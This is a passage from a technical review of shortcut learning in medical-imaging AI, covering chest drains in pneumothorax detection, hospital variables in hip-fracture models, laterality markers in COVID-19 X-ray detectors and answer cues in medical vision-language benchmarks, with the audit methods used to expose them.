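Zech and colleagues also warned in 2018 that a pneumothorax model might learn to detect chest drains. Other researchers had already noticed drains in many of the NIH images labelled with pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured how much drains affected performance. "Hidden stratification" is their term for unlabelled subgroups within a diagnosis that can make an average score misleading.

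A radiologist reviewed the false positives and false negatives of Zech's publicly available reconstruction of CheXNet, and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set according to whether the patient had a drain.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
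| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. An automatic warning would be most useful for untreated patients, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

The team also tried to find the subgroup automatically. They used k-means to cluster the pneumothorax images by the features the network had computed, then compared error rates between clusters. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so clustering could have led a reviewer to the drains without a heatmap. On bone X-rays, clustering barely separated images with metal hardware from those without.

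The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network relied on drains. Patients with drains could have had more obvious pneumothoraces, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels for these patients to be more accurate. Tests that also vary whether patients without a pneumothorax have a drain, such as the reversed test set that Kina and Petersen later built, provide stronger evidence.

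Drains can also make a model look biased against one sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a gap in pneumothorax performance between men and women in CheXpert, where drains are more common in one sex than the other. The gap was significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the drains (p > 0.1). They concluded that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the gap.

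### Matching hip-fracture patients on hospital records

Hospital records can reveal cues that are hard to see in an image. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. Each image came with five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department, the technician and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

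They used Inception-v3, a network trained on everyday photographs, to turn each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. They compressed these into ten and fitted a simple statistical model to predict each variable. All 20 predictions, including fracture, were better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for priority and 0.78 for fracture.

The hospital variables predicted fracture better than the X-ray did. A model that used only the variables available when the technician took the image had an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it (p = 0.97). The variables can predict fracture because doctors consider how likely a fracture seems when they decide where to send a patient and how urgently to order a scan.

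To find out whether the image model was using the same information, the team changed the test set but not the model. They kept all 207 test images with fractures and chose about the same number without, either at random or by picking those that most closely resembled the fracture cases on a given set of variables. If patients with and without fractures have similar ages, scanners and priorities, a model can't use those variables to tell them apart.

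| How the team chose the controls | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Full test set, no selection | 0.78 |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last value has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model was no longer detectably better than guessing. Matching on age and sex, the usual precaution, had almost no effect. Patient variables don't explain the whole drop to 0.67, because matching on symptoms also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two most common scanners.

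This is good evidence that the model relied on information correlated with the records, although it doesn't show which visible features carried it. A heatmap would have been a poor tool for detecting this reliance, since "priority order" has no location in an X-ray.

But this was an unusually weak fracture detector. The team shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and had only 572 training images with fractures. Compressing the features into ten numbers probably weakened it further. Those numbers preserved the largest differences between images, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. The compression could easily have removed a faint fracture line while keeping obvious signs of the scanner.

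A better hip-fracture model, developed in Adelaide, did not show the same weakness. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on its predictions, its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls. The model was trained on about twice as many images, with more reliable labels and a higher proportion of fractures. A separate network first cropped each image to the hip joint, which removes markers at the edge and preserves fine detail.

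The comparison is not entirely equal, because the Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on. Cropping also may not remove all signs of an image's source, since Dack and Dai could identify the source of chest X-rays from the lungs and heart alone. The Adelaide result is still a useful counterexample, because hospital information was a possible shortcut for both models, but only the Mount Sinai model's performance collapsed when matching made that information useless for prediction.

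### Why a cross-site test can miss these cues

A cross-site test exposes a shortcut only when the link between cue and disease changes at the new hospital. Doctors almost everywhere order portable X-rays for very ill patients and treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a model that uses these cues may also do well at the new hospital. Shortcuts based on the direction of the X-ray beam or the patient's sex can also carry over between hospitals.

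Data from a university hospital in Munich show how large this effect can be. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested a public version of CheXNet, trained on NIH images, on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. A chest tube was visible in 73% of the 1,476 images with a pneumothorax and 13% of the 4,782 without one. A program that only checked for a tube would detect pneumothorax with an AUC of (1 + 0.733 − 0.131) / 2, or 0.80.

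CheXNet had an AUC of 0.722 to 0.818 on the same images, depending on the size of the pneumothorax, compared with the 0.889 its developers had reported on NIH data. Harder images could explain the drop, because a pneumothorax is more difficult to see when the patient is lying down. The reason became much clearer when the Munich team separated the images by whether they showed a tube.

| Images with pneumothorax | Images without pneumothorax | AUC, across three size groups |
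|---|---|---|
| With tube | Without tube | 0.801–0.875 |
| All | All | 0.722–0.818 |
| Without tube | With tube | 0.483–0.593 |

In the bottom row, where the tube is a misleading cue, CheXNet performed close to chance. Its AUC was only 0.550 even for the largest pneumothoraces, those more than 2 cm wide. It had learned something about the disease, since it reached an AUC of 0.719 on a separate set of emergency X-rays that contained no tubes, though the consensus of three radiology residents reached 0.964 on that set.

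The team could detect the drain shortcut in the external test in Munich only because they had recorded which patients had tubes. The overall AUC would not have revealed it. Most public X-ray collections lack this kind of information, and Badgeley and colleagues point out that the largest ones also omit details of the scanner and the hospital's procedures.

Another remedy is to train the network on the disease's location. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), radiologists and supervised students outlined the air gap around the lung in the training images, and a network learned to locate the gap and classify the X-ray. On Munich patients with a pneumothorax on one side, the final version had an AUC of 0.892 for those with tubes and 0.831 for those without. An earlier version, with outlines for 47% of its positive training images, had AUCs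 of 0.767 and 0.601.

The outlines probably helped, but the final version was also trained on images from several clinical sites, including some from the Munich hospital. A gap between patients with and without tubes remained, although it was no longer significant for pneumothoraces larger than 1 cm.

Even a cue that works everywhere can be a problem, because doctors often have the same information already. A clinician orders a portable X-ray to find out whether a very ill patient has pneumonia. If the model raises its score because the X-ray is portable, the score partly repeats the clinician's own suspicion as though it were a new finding.

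Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting for hip fractures. They combined the image model's prediction with the five patient variables in a formula that treated them as independent evidence, as a doctor might if unaware that the model had already inferred some of them from the image. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the images and patient variables together, which could allow for the overlap. The loss was small, and the combined prediction was still better than the patient variables alone (0.79). Double counting could do more harm to a patient who doesn't fit the usual pattern, such as someone who arrives with an untreated pneumothorax and no drain.

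### Vision-language models

Several newer models, which learn to match medical images with written descriptions, also do better when a drain is present. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. They classified each X-ray by checking whether it matched the phrase "Chest pneumothorax" or "Chest No Findings" more closely.

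Five of the six models performed better on NIH images when the patients with pneumothorax had drains. The gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a prevalence-adjusted measure of precision and recall, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception was CXR-CLIP, but its result isn't reassuring because it did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on the team's other dataset.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller difference in one of the same models. They froze MedCLIP's image network and trained a simple classifier on its features to detect pneumothorax in NIH images. The AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. However, each value appears to compare ill and healthy patients with the same drain status. Drain status can't help separate patients who share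 it, so the classifier could rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap on this test.

The drain labels were also unreliable. People had labelled drains in the images with pneumothorax, but a network had labelled the rest. The network labelled 46% of the test images without pneumothorax as having drains, while the Munich team found drains in 13%. Pedersen and colleagues also looked at five images and saw drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

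Many vision-language models are now tested on multiple-choice questions that each include a medical image. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 7,706 such questions from six collections for cues that could give away the answer. Their catalogue of possible cues includes portable-scanner markers, bedside equipment, drains and implants, but they did not measure how portable markers affect accuracy.

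An initial screen found 955 device or material cues in 13,940 images. In a separate review of 1,347 candidate cases, the team confirmed only 9 as shortcuts and considered 48 borderline. A drain is often a legitimate part of the question, for instance one about a complication of treatment. The team did not test how removing devices would change accuracy, because erasing a tube or implant could alter the medical content of the image.

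They did run image-editing tests on arrows, circles and similar marks that point to the abnormality. They removed these marks from 200 images and asked the models the same questions again. Accuracy fell by an average of about 1.1 percentage points across all 16 model configurations. The largest fall was 3.75 points, while accuracy barely changed for some models, including GPT-5.4.

The wording of the answers had a larger effect. In each test below, the team rewrote answer options to remove a cue while keeping the same correct answer.

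| Cue removed from the answer options | Questions | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is noticeably the longest | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Only the correct answer has a phrase such as a location or direction | 101 | −4.77 points |
| Wrong answers contain words such as "always" or "never" | 101 | −3.50 points |

The models could also answer many questions without the image. Across 13 configurations of openly available models, accuracy averaged 62.63% with the image, question and answer options, and 53.96% without the image. With only the answer options, it averaged 29.71%, compared with about 22% for guessing.

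Wang and colleagues then assembled 1,000 questions that were harder to answer by these routes. Accuracy on this subset was 26.59% with everything provided and 5.21% without the image. The accuracy without the image is far below the roughly 20% expected from guessing, probably because the team selected questions that models tended to get wrong without it. New models may find other ways to answer the same questions from the text.

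## COVID-19 detectors: from failed external tests to swapped markers

Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, two medical students at the University of Washington, and their supervisor, Su-In Lee, measured how much a marker changes a network's diagnosis, which Zech and colleagues had not done. In their 2020 paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, they audited COVID-19 detectors. They first tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals and then drew heatmaps. Next they trained another kind of network to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. Finally, they edited X-rays by hand to measure the effect of markers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021.

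Dozens of studies had reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explained that researchers had published instructions for building their models instead of the trained models, so the team had to build its own versions. The audit therefore provides evidence about a common way of building these models rather than any particular product.

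The first reason for suspicion was that so few X-rays of COVID-19 were available. The team expected this to make these models prone to confounding, according to the students' department, the Allen School (2021).

### Worst-case confounding

Developers typically took COVID-19 X-rays from GitHub-COVID, an online collection gathered from scientific papers and websites, and added negative X-rays from a large existing collection. DeGrave and colleagues built Dataset I this way, using NIH images as the negatives. For Dataset II, they took both positive and negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, hoping that more similar sources would offer fewer shortcuts.

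| Dataset | Source | X-rays | COVID-positive | AP view | Mean age | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | GitHub-COVID | 408 | 312 | 26.0% | 57.0 | 35.8% |
| I | NIH | 112,120 | 0 | 40.0% | 46.9 | 43.5% |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 1,596 | 58.1% | 61.2 | 43.2% |
| II | PadChest | 96,270 | 0 | 4.7% | 65.5 | 50.9% |

In an AP view, the X-ray beam passes through the patient from front to back, and in a PA view, from back to front.

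Confounding is worst when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the side marker, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Dataset II fits this description, even though its positive and negative images come from the same region, and Dataset I comes very close. The preprint's main text treats the GitHub images as positive, but 96 of the 408 were not labelled as COVID-19, and most of those showed other kinds of pneumonia.

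A model that recognised only the source would have an AUC of 1 on Dataset II. On Dataset I, it would rank every positive above the 112,120 NIH negatives and tie it with the 96 GitHub negatives, for an AUC of (112,120 + 48) / 112,216, or 0.9996. An internal test on either dataset therefore can't distinguish a model that reads lungs perfectly from one that ignores them. In the most skewed collections that Zech and colleagues engineered, knowing the hospital gave an AUC of only 0.76.

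This structure also defeats the common remedy of training a network to discard information about an image's source. If source and diagnosis coincide, the network can't discard one without the other. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this rules out unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular family of methods.

### Half the performance lost on the other dataset

The team trained DenseNet-121 networks on each dataset, using five random splits of the images, and tested them on both. The AUCs in the preprint are averages over the five runs.

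| Training data | Internal test | Test on the other dataset | Loss of AUC above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 | 60% |

DeGrave and colleagues describe the first drop as a loss of half the model's performance, which makes sense if performance means the amount by which the AUC exceeds 0.5, as in the last column. The Allen School's statement that accuracy fell by half is less precise, since the AUC itself fell by about a quarter.

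The team considered several explanations other than shortcuts. One was that a large network learns irrelevant details that a simpler model would miss, so they tried AlexNet, an older, simpler network, and a logistic regression on 1,024 fixed features from a network trained on everyday photographs. They also replaced the original network's 15 outputs, for COVID-19 and 14 other findings, with a single output. The alternatives had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.74 on the other dataset, so none solved the problem.

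Another possibility was that the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently. X-rays in scientific papers probably show obvious disease. Valencia's labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The team relabelled the Valencia images so that an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19. When networks were trained with these labels, their AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.973 internally and rose from 0.70 to 0.74 on Dataset I.

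The gap remained large, so the difference in labels doesn't explain most of it for networks trained on Dataset II. The check is less informative about networks trained on Dataset I, which were tested on Valencia patients who may have had no visible disease. Even a network that read lungs perfectly would have missed such patients, and this could explain some of the fall from 0.992 to 0.76.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap with the same two Valencia sources. They trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.96 on new images from those sources and 0.63 on images from elsewhere. When they used German images for COVID-19 and NIH images for other pneumonia, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

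Ben Ahmed and colleagues had cropped their images to a box around the lungs to reduce the influence of letters, dates and arrows near the edges. The gap persisted, so text at the edges is unlikely to be the only shortcut in such data. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) later showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness can also act as shortcuts.

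### Expected Gradients heatmaps

To look for specific cues, DeGrave and colleagues drew heatmaps with Expected Gradients. This method gives each pixel its own value, so it avoids the coarse grid of a class activation map. The value for pixel i of an X-ray x is:

φ_i(x) = E[ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ]

Here f is the network's score for COVID-19, and x′ is a reference image drawn at random from a background set D. α is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It sets the blend x′ + α(x − x′), which is the reference image when α is 0 and the X-ray when α is 1. The derivative measures how sensitive the score is to pixel i in that blend. The method multiplies this sensitivity by x_i − x′_i, the difference between the X-ray and the reference at that pixel, and E is the average of the result over many random choices of x′ and α.

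In the earlier two-pixel example, the score is 3x₁ + x₂ and the pixel values are 0 and 5. A plain gradient gives the pixels 3 and 1, while Expected Gradients with an all-black reference, (0, 0), gives them 0 and 5. With a reference of (2, 1), it gives (0 − 2) × 3 = −6 and (5 − 1) × 1 = 4. The first result is negative because that pixel is darker than in the reference. Averaging over the two references gives −3 and 4.5, which add up to 1.5, the image's score of 5 minus the references' average score of 3.5.

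The blending matters when a score levels off. Suppose the score equals a pixel's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything brighter. At a value of 4 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would leave the pixel dark. Blending moves the pixel from a reference value of 0 up to 4, and the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of that path and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 0.25, and multiplying it by the change of 4 gives the pixel its full contribution of 1.

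Expected Gradients extends an earlier method, Integrated Gradients, which uses a single reference image, usually an all-black one. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* that the difference between the image and a black reference, x_i − x′_i, is zero at every black pixel, so the map can never highlight one. This would be a serious limitation for X-rays, where a black corner might be a clue to the source. DeGrave and colleagues used COVID-negative training images as references, so their maps show which pixels account for the difference between an X-ray's score and the average score of negative X-rays. For several X-rays they also tried references from the other dataset and got similar maps.

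The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted other areas. In one negative X-ray, the lungs and the laterality marker stood out. In one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm was bright. Across many images, the maps also highlighted the edges, the outline of the heart, and arrows that appeared only in the GitHub images. Radiologists don't routinely use these areas to look for COVID-19. Janizek said in the Allen School's article that a model may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only after looking at many.

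A bright patch outside the lungs could mean that the network relies on the wrong area or that the heatmap is wrong. To find out which, the team took 100 X-rays that a network had classified as negative. In each, they selected the 10% of pixels with the largest heatmap values and replaced them with the corresponding pixels from an average COVID-positive X-ray. This changed the network's scores significantly more than replacing the same number of random pixels. The heatmaps were therefore better than chance at finding pixels that affected the scores, although this test doesn't establish that any particular marker or corner affected them.

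### Turning negative X-rays into positive ones

A heatmap can highlight the diaphragm without showing whether its shape, brightness or position affects the score. The team's next method, CycleGAN, produces a new version of the X-ray in which a person can see what has changed.

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) developed CycleGAN in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. It converts images from one collection to the style of another, for example turning horses into zebras, and doesn't need matching pairs of images. This is essential for the COVID-19 task because nobody has a second X-ray of each NIH patient that differs only in COVID-19 and the other features that distinguish the GitHub images.

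The method trains four networks together. A generator G turns negative X-rays (X) into positive-looking ones, and a generator F turns positive X-rays (Y) into negative-looking ones. For each class, a discriminator tries to tell real X-rays from generated ones. The loss for G and its discriminator D_Y is:

L_GAN = E[ln D_Y(Y)] + E[ln(1 − D_Y(G(X)))]

D_Y gives the probability that an image is a real positive X-ray. If it gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the loss is 2 × ln 0.9, or −0.21. The loss falls to 2 × ln 0.5, or −1.39, if D_Y can't distinguish them and gives every image 0.5. Training adjusts D_Y to raise the loss and G to lower it, so G learns to produce images that look like real positives.

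This loss alone would let G ignore the patient and return any convincing positive X-ray, which would make a before-and-after comparison useless. CycleGAN therefore adds a penalty for failing to recover the original image after a round trip:

L_cyc = E[‖F(G(X)) − X‖₁] + E[‖G(F(Y)) − Y‖₁]

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. To keep this penalty low, G has to preserve enough of the patient's anatomy for F to reconstruct the original.

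The trained generators increased the opacity of both lungs to make X-rays look positive and reduced it to make them look negative. This is consistent with how COVID-19 appears to radiologists, so the datasets contained signs of disease that a network could learn. But the generators also frequently added or removed laterality markers and other annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

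These images show more about each cue than the heatmaps did, including the direction of the change. On their own, though, they are evidence about the datasets, not the COVID-19 detectors, because CycleGAN learns from the images without using a detector.

The team then ran the detectors on the altered images. Measured against the original diagnoses, AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.14 for one dataset and 0.11 for the other. The detectors now usually ranked originally negative X-rays above originally positive ones, so the generators had changed most of what the detectors used. But the generators changed lungs, markers and borders at once, and possibly fine textures that a person would not notice, so this test can't show which change mattered.

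### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

In the last step, DeGrave and colleagues changed one feature at a time. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray whose heatmaps had highlighted them, then ran the network again. Separately, they copied the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive ones.

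They measured the effect in log odds. If p is the probability of COVID-19, the log odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The probabilities in this table were calculated from the log odds in the preprint.

| Edit | Log odds | Probability of COVID-19 | Empirical p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray given the negative marker | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% | 0.001 |
| Negative X-ray given the positive marker | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 49.8% | 0.005 |
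| Shoulders moved in a negative X-ray | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% | 0.005 |
| Shoulders moved in a second negative X-ray | −8.75 → −3.33 | 0.02% → 3.5% | 0.007 |

Replacing one small marker raised the negative X-ray's log odds by 13.85. This multiplied the odds by e^13.85, or about 1.04 million, and moved the network's prediction from almost certainly negative to almost even odds. The opposite swap lowered the positive X-ray's log odds by 5.63, which divided the odds by about 279. The network still gave that X-ray a 98.8% probability of COVID-19, so it must have been using other features too.

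Moving the shoulders raised the log odds by 6.57 according to the figure caption, or 6.47 according to the scores printed beside the images. Either increase multiplies the odds by several hundred, but the probability started so low that it stayed below 1%. The diagnosis would not have changed at a threshold of 50%, but it could have changed at the much lower threshold a clinic might choose for a disease as rare as COVID-19 was in this training data.

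Any edit might change a network's score, so the team compared each marker swap with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. They calculated an empirical p-value as (r + 1) / (n + 1), where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that had a larger effect in the same direction. For the positive X-ray, no random swap lowered the score by more than the marker swap did, so the p-value is 1/1,001, or 0.000999. For the negative X-ray, the reported p-value of 0.005 corresponds to four random swaps with a larger effect (5/1,001 = 0.004995), perhaps because they overlapped the marker.

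Adding 1 to both numbers counts the marker swap as one of the 1,001 edits. If the swap were no different from the random edits, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top five would be 5/1,001. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that the simpler ratio r/n is usually too small. When r = 0, that ratio gives a probability of zero, which a limited number of random trials cannot justify.

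Each of these p-values applies to a single X-ray and is based on 1,000 patches, not 1,000 patients. A value of 0.001 is strong evidence that the marker mattered in that image, but it doesn't show how often markers matter.

A random patch is also a weak control for a marker, because most patches contain no bright, sharp-edged object. A second pair of X-rays, where the heatmaps had not highlighted the markers, provided a better control. Swapping those markers changed the log odds by only 0.01 and 0.09 (p = 0.251 and 0.900). The networks therefore did not react strongly to every pasted marker, and the heatmaps correctly distinguished markers that affected the score from those that didn't. This is the study's most direct evidence that the heatmaps were useful, but it comes from only four X-rays.

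### Which finding needed which step

The team did not need a heatmap to discover that the detectors transferred badly. They suspected a problem from the way developers had assembled the data, and the cross-site test confirmed it.

The heatmaps helped to identify specific cues, although laterality markers were already an obvious candidate after the 2018 pneumonia study. The team also found a simpler method that needs no trained network. They averaged all the X-rays in each of the four collections, and the average images showed differences in the markers and borders. This method works for features that appear in roughly the same place in every image, but would probably miss arrows, which can point anywhere.

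The shoulders are a better example of a cue that the heatmaps helped to discover, because a researcher listing likely shortcuts in advance could easily have left them out. The maps highlighted shoulders and collarbones in positive X-rays but not in negative ones, which led the team to suspect that the network relied on shoulders appearing in the upper corners. When they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the upper corners, the heatmap highlighted them too.

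DeGrave and colleagues needed the edits to confirm that a network relied on the markers or shoulders, but they did not measure how much these cues contributed to the drop in AUC. That would have required covering or swapping the markers throughout a test set and recalculating the AUC. The markers plausibly caused some of the drop from 0.992 to 0.76, but Ben Ahmed and colleagues' result with cropped images suggests that they did not cause all of it.

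### Whether a cross-site test is enough

DeGrave and colleagues argued that testing a model at a new hospital is not sufficient, because some shortcuts also work there. They also argued that explanation methods should be required before clinical use.

To support the first conclusion, they trained separate networks to identify the patient's sex and whether an X-ray was AP or PA. These networks had AUCs of about 0.95 to 0.99 on the dataset not used to train them. A COVID-19 detector could therefore recognise both features at a new hospital. If the features were linked to COVID-19 there too, they would raise the detector's score without any evidence from the lungs.

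However, a feature that can still be decoded helps only if it is still linked with the disease, and the composition of the two datasets suggests that these features would have helped very little. A model that called every AP image positive would have an AUC of about (1 + 0.581 − 0.047) / 2, or 0.77, on Dataset II. On Dataset I, where AP images are less common in the COVID-19 source, its AUC would be about 0.43. Relying on the AP view would therefore have worsened the cross-site result. Men are more common in the COVID-19 source of both datasets, so the link between sex and COVID-19 would hold across them, but calling every man positive gives an AUC of only about 0.54 in each.

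Positioning is a stronger candidate, because the average images differ in similar ways in both datasets and moving the shoulders in edited images changed the score. The team concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That may be right, but they did not measure how much of the remaining AUC came from positioning, and some of the lost AUC may reflect patients with no visible disease.

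The general point is sound, as the chest drains in Munich showed, even if these datasets are weak evidence for it. But the Munich researchers exposed that shortcut by recording which patients had drains, not by drawing heatmaps. Heatmaps would also be poorly suited to the examples DeGrave and colleagues chose, since sex and beam direction affect much of the image. For such features, testing on groups in which the feature and the disease are unrelated would be more informative.

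Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about clinical use, arguing that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more trustworthy or less biased. They recommended rigorous internal and external validation instead, and cautioned against requiring explanations.

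The two positions are partly compatible. Ghassemi and colleagues were mainly concerned with explanations that accompany a decision about one patient, while DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to audit a model before deployment. An auditor can look at many heatmaps, form a hypothesis and test it by editing images, which a doctor with one patient and one heatmap can't do. The COVID-19 audit supports using heatmaps as a source of hypotheses. It is weaker support for requiring them, because the heatmaps alone would not have established that the detectors relied on the markers.

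Heatmaps can also fail to provide a useful hypothesis. Ben Ahmed and colleagues retrained one of their networks with 80 COVID-19 images and 80 images of other pneumonia from new sources, and its accuracy on those sources improved. They then used Grad-CAM to check whether the network had started to use signs of disease or had just learned the new sources' shortcuts, but the maps were inconclusive.

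DeGrave and Janizek also recommended preventing the problem during data collection by having every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. An image's source would then not determine its diagnosis, although it could still be a useful cue if prevalence differed between hospitals, as it did for pneumonia. They advised developers to involve clinicians in identifying possible confounders and to audit a model before using it elsewhere.

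Some developers still rely on external validation alone. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) describes a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from viral pneumonia and was tested at one independent hospital. The researchers did not mask markers or borders or draw heatmaps, and they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out confounding without such checks.

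## COVID-19 data sources: shortcuts found without heatmaps

DeGrave and colleagues needed a trained COVID-19 detector to draw heatmaps or swap markers. But the fault began in the data, where positive and negative X-rays came from different places, so researchers can look for it without studying a detector. Early in the pandemic, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) did this in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* by hiding the lungs and checking whether a network could still identify which collection an X-ray came from.

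### Telling sources apart without the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni were suspicious because the COVID-19 images for most published detectors all came from the GitHub collection, and because other researchers had already found that networks did worse on X-rays from collections that were not in their training data.

The GitHub collection then held 144 frontal X-rays. Maguolo and Nanni combined it with NIH, CheXpert and a Kaggle collection of 5,863 children's X-rays. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and painted a black square in the middle. The largest square was 300 pixels wide, which covers 69% of a square image. They then trained AlexNet to identify which collection each image came from. They kept images uploaded by the same doctor together in either the training or the test set, as far as the records allowed, to make it harder for the network to recognise a particular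 hospital.

CheXpert images had noticeably stronger contrast, and an image's proportions could also reveal its source. The researchers therefore did another run in which they evened out the contrast and cropped the top and bottom of the images, this time with a 240-pixel square.

| Collections compared | AUC, 300-pixel square | AUC, 240-pixel square, contrast and shape evened out |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and CheXpert | 0.999 | 0.990 |
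| NIH and children's | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CheXpert and children's | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| GitHub and NIH | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| GitHub and CheXpert | 0.987 | 0.957 |
| GitHub and children's | 0.993 | 0.974 |

When every COVID-19 image comes from GitHub, a detector could reach an AUC above 0.9 without seeing most of the lungs. Narin and colleagues reported 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 images from GitHub and 50 healthy ones from the children's collection. AlexNet separated the same two collections with an AUC of 0.993 with the centre of each image blacked out.

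Some lung remained visible around the square, so the images may still have contained a little information about disease. That information can't easily explain the near-perfect separation of NIH and CheXpert, neither of which supplied COVID-19 cases. Maguolo and Nanni regarded their results as a minimum, because the square also hid clues to the source.

The network was worse at recognising the GitHub images than these AUCs suggest. With the largest square, it assigned only 88 of the 144 GitHub images to the right collection out of four, and 59 after the contrast and shape corrections. Doctors around the world had uploaded these images, which therefore had no common look, and the network had mostly learned what the other three collections looked like.

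This also affected a second experiment, which used a cross-site test that should expose a shortcut. AlexNet learned to separate GitHub images from those in two other collections, again with the centres blacked out. It was then tested on new GitHub images and a third collection. With most of the lungs hidden, a fair test should give an AUC near 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 when the third collection was NIH, 0.62 when it was CheXpert and 0.36 when it was the children's X-rays.

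The last value is worse than guessing, probably because the network classified anything that didn't resemble NIH or CheXpert as COVID-19, and the children's X-rays resembled neither. An external test that takes its positives and negatives from different sources can therefore partly measure how closely the new source resembles the training data. The cross-site tests by DeGrave and colleagues also mixed sources this way, so their AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 may partly reflect cues outside the lungs.

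Maguolo and Nanni recommended that any study using the GitHub collection also report how well a network can recognise each image's source. Readers could then judge how much of a detector's score might come from the lungs.

### Cropping to the lungs

If the clues lie outside the lungs, an obvious remedy is to remove everything but the lungs. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021), Teixeira, Pereira, Nanni and colleagues tried this on 2,678 X-rays from eight sources, each showing COVID-19, another kind of pneumonia or no pneumonia. They trained a U-Net, a network that classifies each pixel, to outline the lungs, then blacked out the rest and cropped the image to what remained. They trained three common network designs on the full images and on the lungs alone.

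The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of positive calls that are correct, where 1 is perfect. The best score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 on full images to 0.83 on the lungs alone. For other kinds of pneumonia, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

The team drew heatmaps mainly because the full images had unexpectedly given better results. They ran LIME and Grad-CAM on every test image, rather than a few selected examples, and combined the results into one map for each network, diagnosis and method. The maps for networks trained on full images often highlighted the upper corners, where text usually appears. For two of the three networks, the maps from both methods showed almost no focus on the lungs for normal lungs and other pneumonia.

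Teixeira and colleagues suspected that the words "AP Portable" were a shortcut, since most of the portable X-rays they found showed COVID-19 or other pneumonia. They did not test this by removing only the text, so the words may explain just part of the drop from 0.94 to 0.83.

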